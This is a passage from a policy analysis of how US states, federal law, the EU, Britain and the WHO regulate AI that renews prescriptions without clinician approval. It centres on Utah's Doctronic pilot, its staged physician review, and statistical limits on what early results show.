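The second question would remain even if the FDA cleared the system. Federal law requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law", which Gerke takes to mean a human. Utah could reply that states decide who holds a licence, and that they have extended prescribing powers before, for example to nurse practitioners. That reply would be stronger if Utah had licensed the AI rather than signing a contract that promises not to enforce certain rules.

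In July, the Associated Press reported that the FDA had signalled it would not intervene, a hands-off approach "at least under the current administration" (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. That is consistent with UpDoc's clearance only if the FDA counts the app as a dose calculator rather than a chatbot. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for permission, and Adam Oskowitz said the company tries to avoid getting "too deep into the weeds" on regulation.

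The FDA's signal does not amount to legal permission. The agency has published no decision exempting the pilot, and its leaders could change their minds. Gerke says Utah's programme might already violate federal law. Another state that copied the programme would be relying on the FDA still not to intervene.

Continued inaction by the FDA would also give other companies a reason to avoid review by calling their products medical practice rather than medical devices. UpDoc submitted evidence to the FDA for an app that follows a doctor's plan, while Doctronic launched a system that decides on renewals for 192 drugs, with no sign of FDA review beforehand.

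Requiring full authorisation first would also have a drawback, because a company needs to test its system with real patients to produce good evidence. But federal law already allows such testing through the investigational device exemption, which lets researchers study an unapproved device under rules that normally include ethics review and informed consent. ADVOCATE plans to use this exemption, and Utah could require a company to do the same before ending physician review.

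### The Healthy Technology Act

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would answer Gerke's second question by adding AI to the federal definition of a practitioner who can prescribe, provided that a state statute and the FDA had both authorised it. The bill would not be enough to authorise Utah's pilot in its present form, because Doctronic would still need the FDA's decision. It is also unclear whether a temporary contract made under Utah's AI law would count as authorisation by statute.

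Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill in January 2025. It had not left committee by April 2026, according to Bressman. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so a company should not plan on it becoming law.

Dual approval could also produce conflicts. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, warns that the FDA could regulate a product as a device while a state restricts it under medical practice laws.

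### How Europe, Britain and the WHO handle the same choice

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least Class IIa, even if a doctor reviews everything it suggests. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to an operation, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation, called a notified body, examines products in all three classes. ChestLink, which clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, has a Class IIb certificate, and the skin cancer software DERM has a Class III certificate.

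The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most AI devices that a notified body must examine. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The Act does not require a clinician to approve each medical decision, so a service could comply by having trained staff monitor it and intervene when needed. The 2024 text applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the date to 2 August 2028.

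Other EU laws come closer to requiring a human. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. The patient's explicit consent may permit such decisions, but the patient can still ask for a human to intervene. EU drug law defines a prescription as an order issued by a qualified professional, so a European company copying Doctronic would need more than a device certificate.

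In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates devices, and NICE separately attached conditions to its 2025 support for DERM. The product must keep the necessary regulatory approvals, and the company and hospitals must collect evidence over three years on how its decisions compare with those of dermatologists who assess photographs, and on how well it works on black and brown skin. NICE will then review its advice, but in the meantime some patients face a risk that is still uncertain.

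The WHO's recommendation on tuberculosis goes furthest in replacing human readers of chest X-rays, but it covers only the step before the sputum test. The recommendation is conditional and rests on evidence the WHO rated as low-certainty. The WHO accepted weaker evidence than a rich country might because many tuberculosis programmes have no radiologist.

Device regulators and health advisers mostly ask for proof of performance. The requirement for a human comes mainly from laws on who may prescribe.

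| Law or adviser | Must a human make or approve each decision? | Proof of performance |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device law | No | Depends on the device's class; eye-screening software needs clinical data and must meet the other special controls |
| US federal drug law | Yes, on Gerke's reading | None for the prescriber |
| EU device regulation | No | Clinical evidence, with closer scrutiny in higher classes |
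| EU AI Act, once it applies | No, but people must be able to oversee and stop the system | Testing for accuracy and robustness |
| EU drug law | Yes, a qualified professional issues the prescription | None for the prescriber |
| NICE, on DERM | No | Existing approvals, plus three years of further evidence |
| WHO, on tuberculosis | No, but a sputum test follows a positive X-ray | Each programme sets and checks its own threshold |

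A company that reads retinal photographs can win permission to work without a clinician by producing better evidence, but one that renews prescriptions may still need legislators to change the law, even if its evidence is excellent.

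## Getting permission under the laws on medical practice

Every American state requires a licence to practise medicine, which includes prescribing drugs. States license people who have a medical degree, have trained under supervision and have passed national exams, so software cannot qualify. An AI that issues a prescription therefore breaks state law unless legislators change the law or the state agrees not to enforce it.

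Renewals fall under the same rule. If a doctor prescribes 90 tablets with three refills, the pharmacist can dispense those refills without asking anyone. Once they run out, the patient needs a new authorisation, which is the renewal. Only licensed prescribers can give it, and pharmacists generally don't qualify, according to Mello's 2026 commentary in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. News reports often call renewals refills too, which makes the AI's job sound more like a pharmacist's than it is.

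Doctors are at risk as well as the company, because a prescription normally carries a clinician's name. A doctor who lets her name be used for decisions she did not make could face discipline for unprofessional conduct.

### Utah's promise not to enforce the law

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (S.B. 149), passed in 2024, created the state's AI office and let it negotiate regulatory mitigation agreements in any regulated field. Before its agreement with Doctronic, the office signed agreements with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

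The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant an agreement only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs it, according to the office's FAQ. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Neither body can use an agreement to rewrite a rule for everyone, because that requires legislation or formal rulemaking. Each agreement must limit its scope and set out safeguards, disclosures to consumers and reporting duties.

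Schedule A of the Doctronic agreement lists the rules that the licensing division will not enforce.

| Rule | Whom it would normally catch | What the division agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unlicensed practice | Doctronic | No enforcement over renewals that follow the agreed protocol |
| Rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct | The clinicians named on the prescriptions | No enforcement against a clinician solely for being the named prescriber, if she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider |
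| Telehealth standards | The AI system, which the agreement treats as a telehealth provider | The system counts as meeting several standards if it follows the protocol, and is exempt from some others |

The telehealth terms matter because Utah normally bars providers from prescribing to patients they have no relationship with solely on the basis of an online questionnaire or a history the patient supplies. Doctronic's system relies heavily on the patient's answers, though it also checks a pharmacy database. The agreement also exempts the system from having to create a medical record and make it available to each patient. Without that record, a patient's own doctor may find it harder to learn what the AI asked and how the patient answered.

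A named prescriber who talks to a patient loses this protection and becomes answerable for her own advice, which makes sense. The awkward side effect is that a prescriber who is worried about a renewal would have to pass the case to a colleague, rather than phone the patient herself, to stay protected.

The state's public account is more reassuring than the contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that licensed professionals are responsible for what each tool does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". This is true of a Doctronic doctor who treats an escalated patient, but not of the named prescriber, because Schedule A suspends enforcement of those standards against her.

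This part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement also mistakenly cites the conduct rules for physicians and physician assistants as part of Title 59 of the Utah Code, which covers taxes, instead of Title 58. The links lead to the right rules, so the intention is clear, but a doctor relying on the promise should ask for a correction.

Schedule A covers only the prescription renewals that Doctronic sends to Utah-licensed pharmacists for Utah residents. It binds only the licensing division. Other state bodies and injured patients keep their legal remedies. No clause expressly protects a pharmacist who fills a renewal, although allowing Doctronic to send it implies that the pharmacist may accept it. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* warns that the policy raises questions for pharmacies and providers that work across state lines.

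### What Doctronic must do in return

The company keeps its protection only while it meets the agreement's conditions:

- Before discussing a renewal, it must give the patient its name and contact details, tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, explain how it will use and share her data, and tell her how to complain to the state. She must acknowledge this before she can continue.
- It must report to the AI office every month. Besides the numbers of renewals and refusals, the reports must cover complaints, trends that its doctors have noticed, and anonymised excerpts from a random sample of cases that went well and badly.
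- It must report any harm from a renewal that it becomes aware of.
- It may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even in anonymised form. It also needs the office's permission to mention the agreement in its marketing.
- Within 30 days of the end of the agreement, it must submit a final report on harm, complaints and lawsuits.

The required disclosures do not cover whether a doctor will check the renewal before the pharmacy fills it, which many patients would want to know. A patient who knows only that she is talking to an AI may assume that a doctor will check it.

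The clause on reporting harm sets no deadline for Doctronic. Utah requires companies in its newer pilots that diagnose and treat patients, such as Nolla, to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A faulty renewal system could issue hundreds of prescriptions before the next monthly report, so Doctronic should have the same deadline.

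The agreement lasts 12 months from October 2025 and allows a single extension of up to 12 months. The state's FAQ says the office may grant up to two extensions, so the statute may now allow more extensions than the contract does. The FAQ also says the office must decide whether to continue the agreement beyond October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reported that Doctronic was still charging $4 in November, which suggests the state let the pilot continue.

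Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company's protection stops as soon as it receives notice. This gives the state a powerful remedy if something goes wrong, but it also makes the service unreliable for patients. Those who depend on it could lose it while their tablets are running out, and the termination clause makes no provision for them.

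### The dispute with the medical board

Doctronic and the state finished signing the agreement on 24 October 2025 and announced it more than ten weeks later, on 6 January 2026. The medical board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that board members learned of the agreement from the news.

On 20 April, eight physicians and three physician assistants from the 14-member Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot until the two sides had talked. They argued that every renewal calls for a fresh assessment and that people with medical backgrounds should review every proposal before it starts (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They said they supported the legislature's wish to explore AI, but accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to patients. They offered no evidence of a financial motive in their letter.

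The state's reply came from Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, and Mark Steinagel, who directs the licensing division. Steinagel had also signed the agreement. Besides pointing to the physician review in Phase One, they gave several answers, as the Utah Department of Commerce's letter shows:

- Several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and proposed many changes, and the state had adopted many of them.
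- The state had no interest in any company's profits.
- The board's role was advisory.
- Letters of this kind may come only out of public meetings, under Utah's open meetings law.

They refused to suspend the pilot, but invited the board to examine its data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists to review them.

The state has the stronger legal position. The statute requires the AI office to consult the agency concerned, which had approved the pilot, and gives the medical board no veto. The point about open meetings is also serious, since a majority of a public body had acted together, but it does not rebut the clinical objections.

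The board also had no evidence that the pilot had hurt anyone. At about the same time, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and its supervising clinicians had disagreed, reviewers rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". The office had received only two monthly reports by then, too few to support firm conclusions.

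The board was right that the state should have consulted it. The board doesn't license anyone by itself, but it knows how doctors handle renewals and what mistakes they make, and asking it would have taken the state very little effort. Perrone reported that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the pilot. The state may still have consulted doctors, as it says it did, but outside reviewers can only advise on the questions someone brings to them.

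The state has since changed its process. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the board now has an AI working group that meets with the office regularly and comments on proposals before approval. The group still cannot block a proposal. In its slides, the State of Utah asks the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

### Mello's assessment

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, published her commentary a month before the dispute and is more sympathetic to the pilot than the board is. She thinks the programme deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", because patients in rural areas may have no doctor nearby, cuts to public insurance will make visits harder to afford, and doctors usually aren't paid for answering renewal requests by email. She also credits the programme's safeguards, including early physician review and the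 restrictions on using patients' data.

Mello's criticisms mostly concern what happens after launch. According to Stanford FSI, there was little evidence on how well the system performed and no plan for an independent evaluation. Stanford Law School's (2026) summary of the same commentary adds that there was no plan to publish the findings of Doctronic's own evaluation. Mello also found the company's accountability for injuries unclear.

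Utah has acted on some of this. According to the State of Utah's slides, an independent evaluation has begun and outsiders will validate the data Doctronic submits. The slides also list Mello as a member of the state's advisory group on health AI. The evaluation will address her criticism only if the state publishes it in enough detail for others to check.

Mello's warning about "scope creep", reported by TechTarget, is harder to resolve. Once a regulator has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially with much less scrutiny than it first faced. The Doctronic agreement makes this possible because the AI office's director can approve changes to the company's protocol in writing, after consulting the licensing division but without a public hearing. The state used the same power to tighten the pilot after the board complained, so removing it would be a mistake. A better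 rule would require the board's public comments before any change that widens what the AI may do.

### Cicero's new kind of provider

A promise not to enforce the law is a poor basis for a permanent service. The Cicero Institute's model bill, *The AI Medical Services Act* (an earlier version of the AI Clinical Services Act), would replace it with a licence for a new provider type called the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The company would hold the licence and have to appoint a physician as medical director, but that doctor would not have to see patients or approve decisions.

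A company would start with a provisional licence lasting up to two years. Its system could work without supervision only if it performed at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider in the same specialty. The new licensing board would set benchmarks for that standard and could also require physicians to review a set number of cases first. With the right licence, the AI could prescribe any drug except controlled substances. Patients would have to acknowledge that their care "does not include routine human clinical oversight", a much clearer warning than Utah requires.

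The bill's weaknesses are in how it distributes power. The governor would appoint all 11 members of the board and could dismiss them at will. Only one seat is reserved for a physician, while four go to people with expertise in fields such as AI, health technology or patient safety. A rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do would need a two-thirds vote, or eight members. Ordinary business needs only a majority of those present, and six members make a quorum, so four votes could be enough to loosen a rule. Cicero justifies the two-thirds requirement by arguing that professions use licensing to keep out competitors. They sometimes do, but the requirement would also make it harder to pass restrictions that have nothing to do with competition.

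The deadlines favour applicants too. If the board took more than 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 where research ethics review was needed, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days, once it had sworn that it met the minimum insurance, safety and reporting requirements. The bill does not clearly limit these provisional licences to supervised systems, so an autonomous system could start prescribing before the board had finished checking the company's evidence.

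During early use, the board could cap the number of patients or confine a service to certain counties, but another clause would exempt consenting patients in "high-need" groups from these limits if a physician refers or vouches for them. These groups include people with several chronic conditions. Someone with diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease may well need care badly, but a renewal is also most likely to go wrong for a patient like this.

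The Cicero Institute's bill would give the new board exclusive authority over AI providers and stop other boards, including existing medical boards, from making rules that restrict them. A protest like the one in Utah would then have even less effect.

Legislators introduced versions of the bill in Iowa and Idaho in March 2026. BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) and *ID H0945* (2026) show both bills in committee, with no record of either passing a chamber. Iowa Public Radio (2026) reported that Cicero's lobbyist was the only person to speak in favour at a hearing in Iowa. Dennis Tibben, who lobbies for a group of independent physicians, wanted a trained human "serving as a safety check" while the models are so new. Montana could be next, according to *Healthcare workers warn*, an article from AFT, a union that represents nurses.

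### Licensing AI as states license doctors

Alon Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department. In his interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes how it would license an AI for a rural clinic that has lost its doctors:

1. The AI sits all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams. It must score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
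2. It works under supervision in the clinic, much as a new doctor does in residency, while clinicians review its cases.
3. It receives a licence for a defined set of tasks in that setting, which it must renew every year or two.

In Bergman's example, the licensed AI takes histories and recommends next steps but does not prescribe without a clinician. It would therefore have less freedom to prescribe than Doctronic's system has in the later phases of Utah's pilot, although it would have passed more tests. The proposal could permit autonomous prescribing later, but a company would have to earn permission task by task.

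The exams are the least useful part of licensing. Eric Bressman supports licensing but argues that a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he points out that a model can excel at test questions and still invent facts, tell patients what they want to hear, or behave unpredictably with real people. An exam works for doctors partly because a person who passes it has usually also learned to examine patients and notice when something is wrong, but nobody can assume that of a model. A regulator would learn far more from the supervised period than from the exams, provided it included enough difficult cases.

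Bressman compares Utah's approach with American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed how uneven medical schools were and led to common standards. He objects that companies now set their own benchmarks and persuade regulators to accept them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies in its FAQ that a company can only propose benchmarks, which the office and the licensing division must approve and publish. That is a fair answer for one pilot, but it does not prevent 50 states from each approving different benchmarks.

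Utah is considering permanent arrangements. In its slides, the state asks the medical board to help assess several options, including AI that works in partnership with a physician, and a physician-style licence with FDA evaluation followed by a "digital residency" under state supervision. The licence option is close to Bergman's plan, except that Utah would run the residency and enforce the licence.

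### States that require a human

Other states have moved in the opposite direction, most clearly on mental health. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or produce treatment plans that they have not reviewed and approved. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Better evidence would not help a company get permission to offer autonomous therapy there, because the law sets no standard that an AI could meet to qualify.

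Laws in other states are narrower. Nevada and Oregon prohibit AI from presenting itself as a health care provider, according to a report republished by POZ. This protects patients from deception, but it mainly governs how an AI is described. The same report describes laws in Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas that stop insurers from relying on AI alone to deny payment for care, but these laws do not prevent an AI from providing care. LexisNexis' *State Legislatures Continue to Tackle AI Use in Healthcare* notes that Texas has also confirmed that health practitioners may use AI in diagnosis. That permission leaves the practitioner in charge.

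The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) counted more than 250 state bills on health AI by August 2025, and only a small fraction had become law. The Pelican Institute's *States Move to Regulate AI in Medicine* argues that legislators cannot foresee how AI will develop, so any list of permitted uses will soon be out of date. This is a good argument against detailed lists, but a weaker one against a ban like Illinois', which legislators can lift when the evidence improves, though they may be slow to do so.

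In a state with no such law, ordinary licensing rules still prohibit autonomous prescribing. Waivers are the quickest way around those rules. Perrone reported that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and the law firm Hooper Lundy lists Arizona and Delaware among the states with similar programmes.

| Route | Who gives permission | What must happen before clinicians stop approving each decision |
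|---|---|---|
| Utah's agreement | The AI office and the licensing division | The company meets the agreed benchmarks and the office approves the next phase |
| Cicero's bill | A new state board | The system matches a reasonably prudent human provider; the board may also require physician review first |
| Bergman's proposal | A new federal office | The system passes exams and a supervised period, and its licence covers the task |
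| Illinois' law on therapy | Nobody | The legislature amends the ban |

### Whether Washington could override the states

Companies that want to operate nationally would prefer a single rule, and the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Another order in 2026 proposed voluntary review of the most powerful models before release.

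None of these orders cancels a state law. Bergman told Penn LDI that only Congress can do that, which is why his group wants a statute. He would accept a federal override only with a real federal standard. He thinks the 2026 order has the wrong focus, because it deals with models before release, while the risk to a patient depends on how a clinic or company uses them. When he and Bressman gave the interview, Congress had passed neither an override nor a standard.

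Even a broad federal law overriding state rules on AI might do little for a company like Doctronic. It could remove Illinois' ban on AI therapy, but the rule that stops an AI from renewing a prescription is usually a general licensing law that does not mention AI. Congress would have to override that law specifically. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would not do so, since it would waive only federal regulations, for up to ten years. The Healthy Technology Act would still require the state's agreement.

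Bergman's plan would make federal certification of an AI's competence binding on the states, but would let them keep control over scope of practice and supervision. Even if an AI were certified as competent to renew prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets, a state could still require a doctor to sign each renewal.

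## Withdrawing clinician review in stages

A regulator that lets an AI prescribe still has to decide how long doctors should keep checking its work. Utah plans to reduce the checks in steps as a company gathers evidence. Whether that is safe depends on how many dangerous decisions the doctors were stopping. Experiments on clinicians who work with AI give some idea of this.

### What clinicians catch when they check AI

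Doctors often gain less from AI than expected. In a 2023 experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI alone was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent evidence, although the AI had read the same image. The team concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give each X-ray either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

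The radiologists did improve when they received the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. This suggests that a reviewer is most useful when she has information the system lacks. Doctronic's reviewers mostly lack such information because they judge each renewal on what the AI has collected. The American College of Physicians points out that a renewal may depend on whether the patient takes the tablets as directed, or on a change in the goals of treatment. A doctor reading the AI's notes can consider these only if the AI asked about them.

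In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, in medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combining them tended to help where people outperformed the AI, and to make results worse where the AI outperformed people. If prescribing follows the same pattern, a doctor's review will lose value as the AI improves and may eventually do harm, as Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors argue.

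Other researchers have planted wrong answers in an AI's output to see whether clinicians notice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms alongside an AI's suggested grades, some deliberately wrong. The same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure, some with predictions from an AI built to make a systematic mistake. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors a chatbot's advice on six cases, and for some of the doctors the advice on three of those cases contained errors.

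| Who took part | Score with correct AI advice, or none | Score with faulty AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists | 79.7% (correct advice) | 19.8% |
| Most experienced radiologists | 82.3% (correct advice) | 45.5% |
| Hospital clinicians | 73.0% (no AI) | 61.7% |
| Doctors in Pakistan | 84.9% (correct advice) | 73.3% (half the advice faulty) |

Experienced radiologists were misled less by the AI's mistakes, but they were still misled. In Jabbour's study, pictures showing which part of an X-ray the AI had relied on made little difference. The doctors in Pakistan were misled even though they had all trained in using AI.

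A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues is closer to the job of approving prescriptions. Twenty primary care doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. Depending on the draft, 35–45% of the doctors sent the faulty reply unchanged.

Reviewers of a good system will see errors much less often than that, and rare errors are harder to spot. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans and colleagues inserted a set of mammograms into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and also showed them to radiologists in a test where half the images contained cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary screening and 12% in the test. A doctor who has approved 300 sound renewals may be similarly prone to missing a bad one.

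### Review as a safety stop

Most of these experiments scored clinicians on how often they reached the right answer. They did not test reviewers whose main job is to stop dangerous decisions, which is the best reply to the claim that review adds little. Holding up a sound renewal usually means a phone call or a day's delay, but letting through a dangerous one may put the patient in hospital.

Suppose an AI approves 10,000 renewals and 10 are seriously wrong. Reviewers catch 4 of the 10 but delay 600 sound renewals. If those delays count as errors, accuracy falls from 99.9% with the AI alone to about 94% with the reviewers. A study that measured only accuracy would make the reviewers look harmful, even though they protected four patients from serious errors.

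At the $5 per review assumed in the earlier cost example, reviewing all 10,000 renewals costs $50,000, or $12,500 for each serious error stopped. That is roughly reasonable if each error would otherwise have led to a $15,000 hospital stay. If the reviewers caught only 1 of the 10 errors, stopping it would cost $50,000, and the money might do more good elsewhere.

The case for keeping review therefore depends on the share of serious errors that reviewers catch, and nobody has published that figure for AI renewals. A company could measure it by adding invented patients with known problems to the reviewers' queue, as airports add fake weapons to luggage scans. One invented patient might take a blood thinner and mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. Doctronic's agreement with Utah doesn't require such a test, though it would be cheap.

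### The stages in Utah

Doctronic set out its stages in the protocol attached to the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce describes similar stages for Legion's psychiatric renewals. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages for Nolla's acne service.

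| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each decision before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient, or for 500 more |
| A physician reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

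Accounts differ on whether Nolla's retrospective stage ends at the 500th patient or covers another 500 and ends at the 600th. Nolla has the shortest period of physician approval, although it is the only one of the three whose AI starts treatment. The short period is defensible because a poor choice of acne cream seldom does lasting damage, but it would be a bad model for a service that starts blood-pressure drugs.

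A more important discrepancy concerns how many of Doctronic's decisions physicians will review. The agreement requires them to review every decision for the 1,000 patients who follow the first 250. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company will sample only 10% of cases in that phase. If each patient made one request, physicians would read about 100 cases rather than 1,000. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote in April that a clinician must review renewals soon after the AI issues them, which fits the agreement better. Utah should publicly clarify the requirement before the phase begins.

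"Soon after" also needs a definition. Many patients ask for a renewal while they still have tablets left, so a doctor who reads the case the next morning can often cancel a bad renewal before it does harm, but three weeks later it is often too late. A deadline tied to the day the patient's current supply runs out would preserve much of the protection of reviewing renewals before they are issued.

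Moving to the next stage should depend on performance as well as patient numbers. The Utah Department of Commerce says Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before it leaves Phase One. The signed agreement lists several measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for them. For Legion, by contrast, physicians must agree with its AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

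A pass mark on 250 requests is a crude test, though. To exceed 98%, Legion can have at most four disagreements. If physicians would agree with a system 97% of the time in the long run, it has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. If they would agree 99% of the time, it has about an 11% chance of failing. A percentage also gives every disagreement the same weight, so four disagreements about a follow-up date count the same as four missed cases of mania. Legion's pass marks would be safer if a single serious error also stopped the move to the next stage until someone had explained it.

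Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, regard the stages as a way to "earn the right to operate fully autonomously". In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, they wrote that the question is whether the AI is safer than the present system, in which patients go without medicine because they cannot get a timely renewal. That is a fair standard, but the stages don't test it, because they compare the AI's decisions with a doctor's on the same requests and include no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way.

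The consumer group Public Citizen objects to the whole design. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" once physicians have checked an initial subset of cases. That description is accurate, but occasional review is enough for some tasks. Insulin pumps, for example, deliver doses without a doctor approving each one. Whether occasional review is enough for renewals depends on the results of the early stages.

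### Utah's first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, all from Phase One. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the main figures from the state's data sheet, and Fierce Healthcare also describes what happened when a second physician looked at the disputed cases. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. This is what the percentages would mean for 1,000 requests:

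| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| The reviewing physician agreed (91%) | 655 |
| The reviewing physician wanted more information (9%) | 65 |
| **AI escalated the case** | **280** |
| The physician agreed that it needed escalation (69%) | 193 |
| The physician thought the AI was overly cautious (31%) | 87 |

Neither account gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The sample must be smaller than the 2,317 requests that the pilot received from January to September, because the results cover only part of that period. Without the number, a reader cannot tell how far chance might have shifted the 91% agreement rate. If there were 200 recommended renewals, the true rate could plausibly be from about 86% to 95%.

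Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. They may have been scrupulous, but their employer needs high agreement to reach the next phase. The state has since started an independent review.

When the first physician asked for more information, such as a confirmatory laboratory result, a second physician reviewed the case and usually thought the information unnecessary. If either physician's approval is enough, the share of renewals counted as appropriate rises from 91% to 97%. In the example of 1,000 requests, neither physician would have approved about 22 of the renewals on the information available.

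The 97% figure is generous because second physicians saw only the disputed cases, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Suppose they had read every recommended renewal and questioned 9% of them, as the first physicians did, with 3% questioned by both. Both physicians would then have approved only 85%. The same reviews could therefore produce a figure of 85% if both physicians must approve, 91% if only the first physician's decision counts, or 97% if approval from either is enough. A regulator should choose the definition before seeing the results.

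Utah told its medical board that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other, according to the state's slides. This suggests that many disagreements reflect differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the AI. It doesn't establish that the AI is as safe as a doctor, because the AI's disagreements with doctors could involve more serious errors. Two doctors may disagree mostly about whether a blood test is recent enough, while the AI may occasionally renew a drug that has already made the patient bleed.

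The mild risk ratings for the disagreements help here, but they cover only cases where a reviewer noticed a problem. A reviewer who missed the same problem as the AI would have recorded an agreement.

The reviewers questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, which suggests they were paying some attention rather than approving everything unread. But if the second physicians were right, about two-thirds of those questions were unnecessary, and the pilot's published figures don't show how many would have prevented harm.

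Even at 97%, Doctronic's results would also have fallen short of Legion's pass mark of more than 98%. The state does not appear to have moved Doctronic out of Phase One too early. About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in that phase, though it had probably served more than 250 patients by then. The state has also changed the contract to decide when each group of drugs may leave Phase One, so a single count of 250 no longer determines when the phase ends.

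### How much 250 patients can show

If physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the serious error rate is about 1.2%. At that rate, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no serious errors in 250 renewals. For any large number of cases without an error, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

| Cases checked with no serious error | Upper 95% limit | Serious errors per 10,000 at that limit |
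|---|---|---|
| 100, as in Nolla's first stage | 3% | 300 |
| 250, as in Doctronic's first phase | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250, as in Doctronic's first two phases | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below these limits. But a regulator who ends pre-issuance review after 250 cases without a serious error has not ruled out 120 serious errors in the next 10,000 renewals, which would be alarming for a blood thinner. If physicians read only 10% of the next 1,000 cases, as Fierce Healthcare describes, they would have reviewed 350 cases in total rather than 1,250, and the limit would be about 0.86% instead of 0.24%.

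These limits assume that cases are independent and that reviewers notice every serious error, and neither assumption is likely to be true. If reviewers notice only half the serious errors, finding none in 1,250 cases gives a limit of about 0.48%.

Repeat requests make the evidence weaker still. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the AI has missed a woman's kidney disease, it may get all three of her renewals wrong, or all three may happen to be safe, so reviewers learn little more from the three cases than from one. If 250 requests came from 125 patients and errors tended to affect all of a patient's drugs, the limit would be closer to 2.4%. Doctronic's agreement avoids part of this problem by counting patients, whereas Legion's stages count requests.

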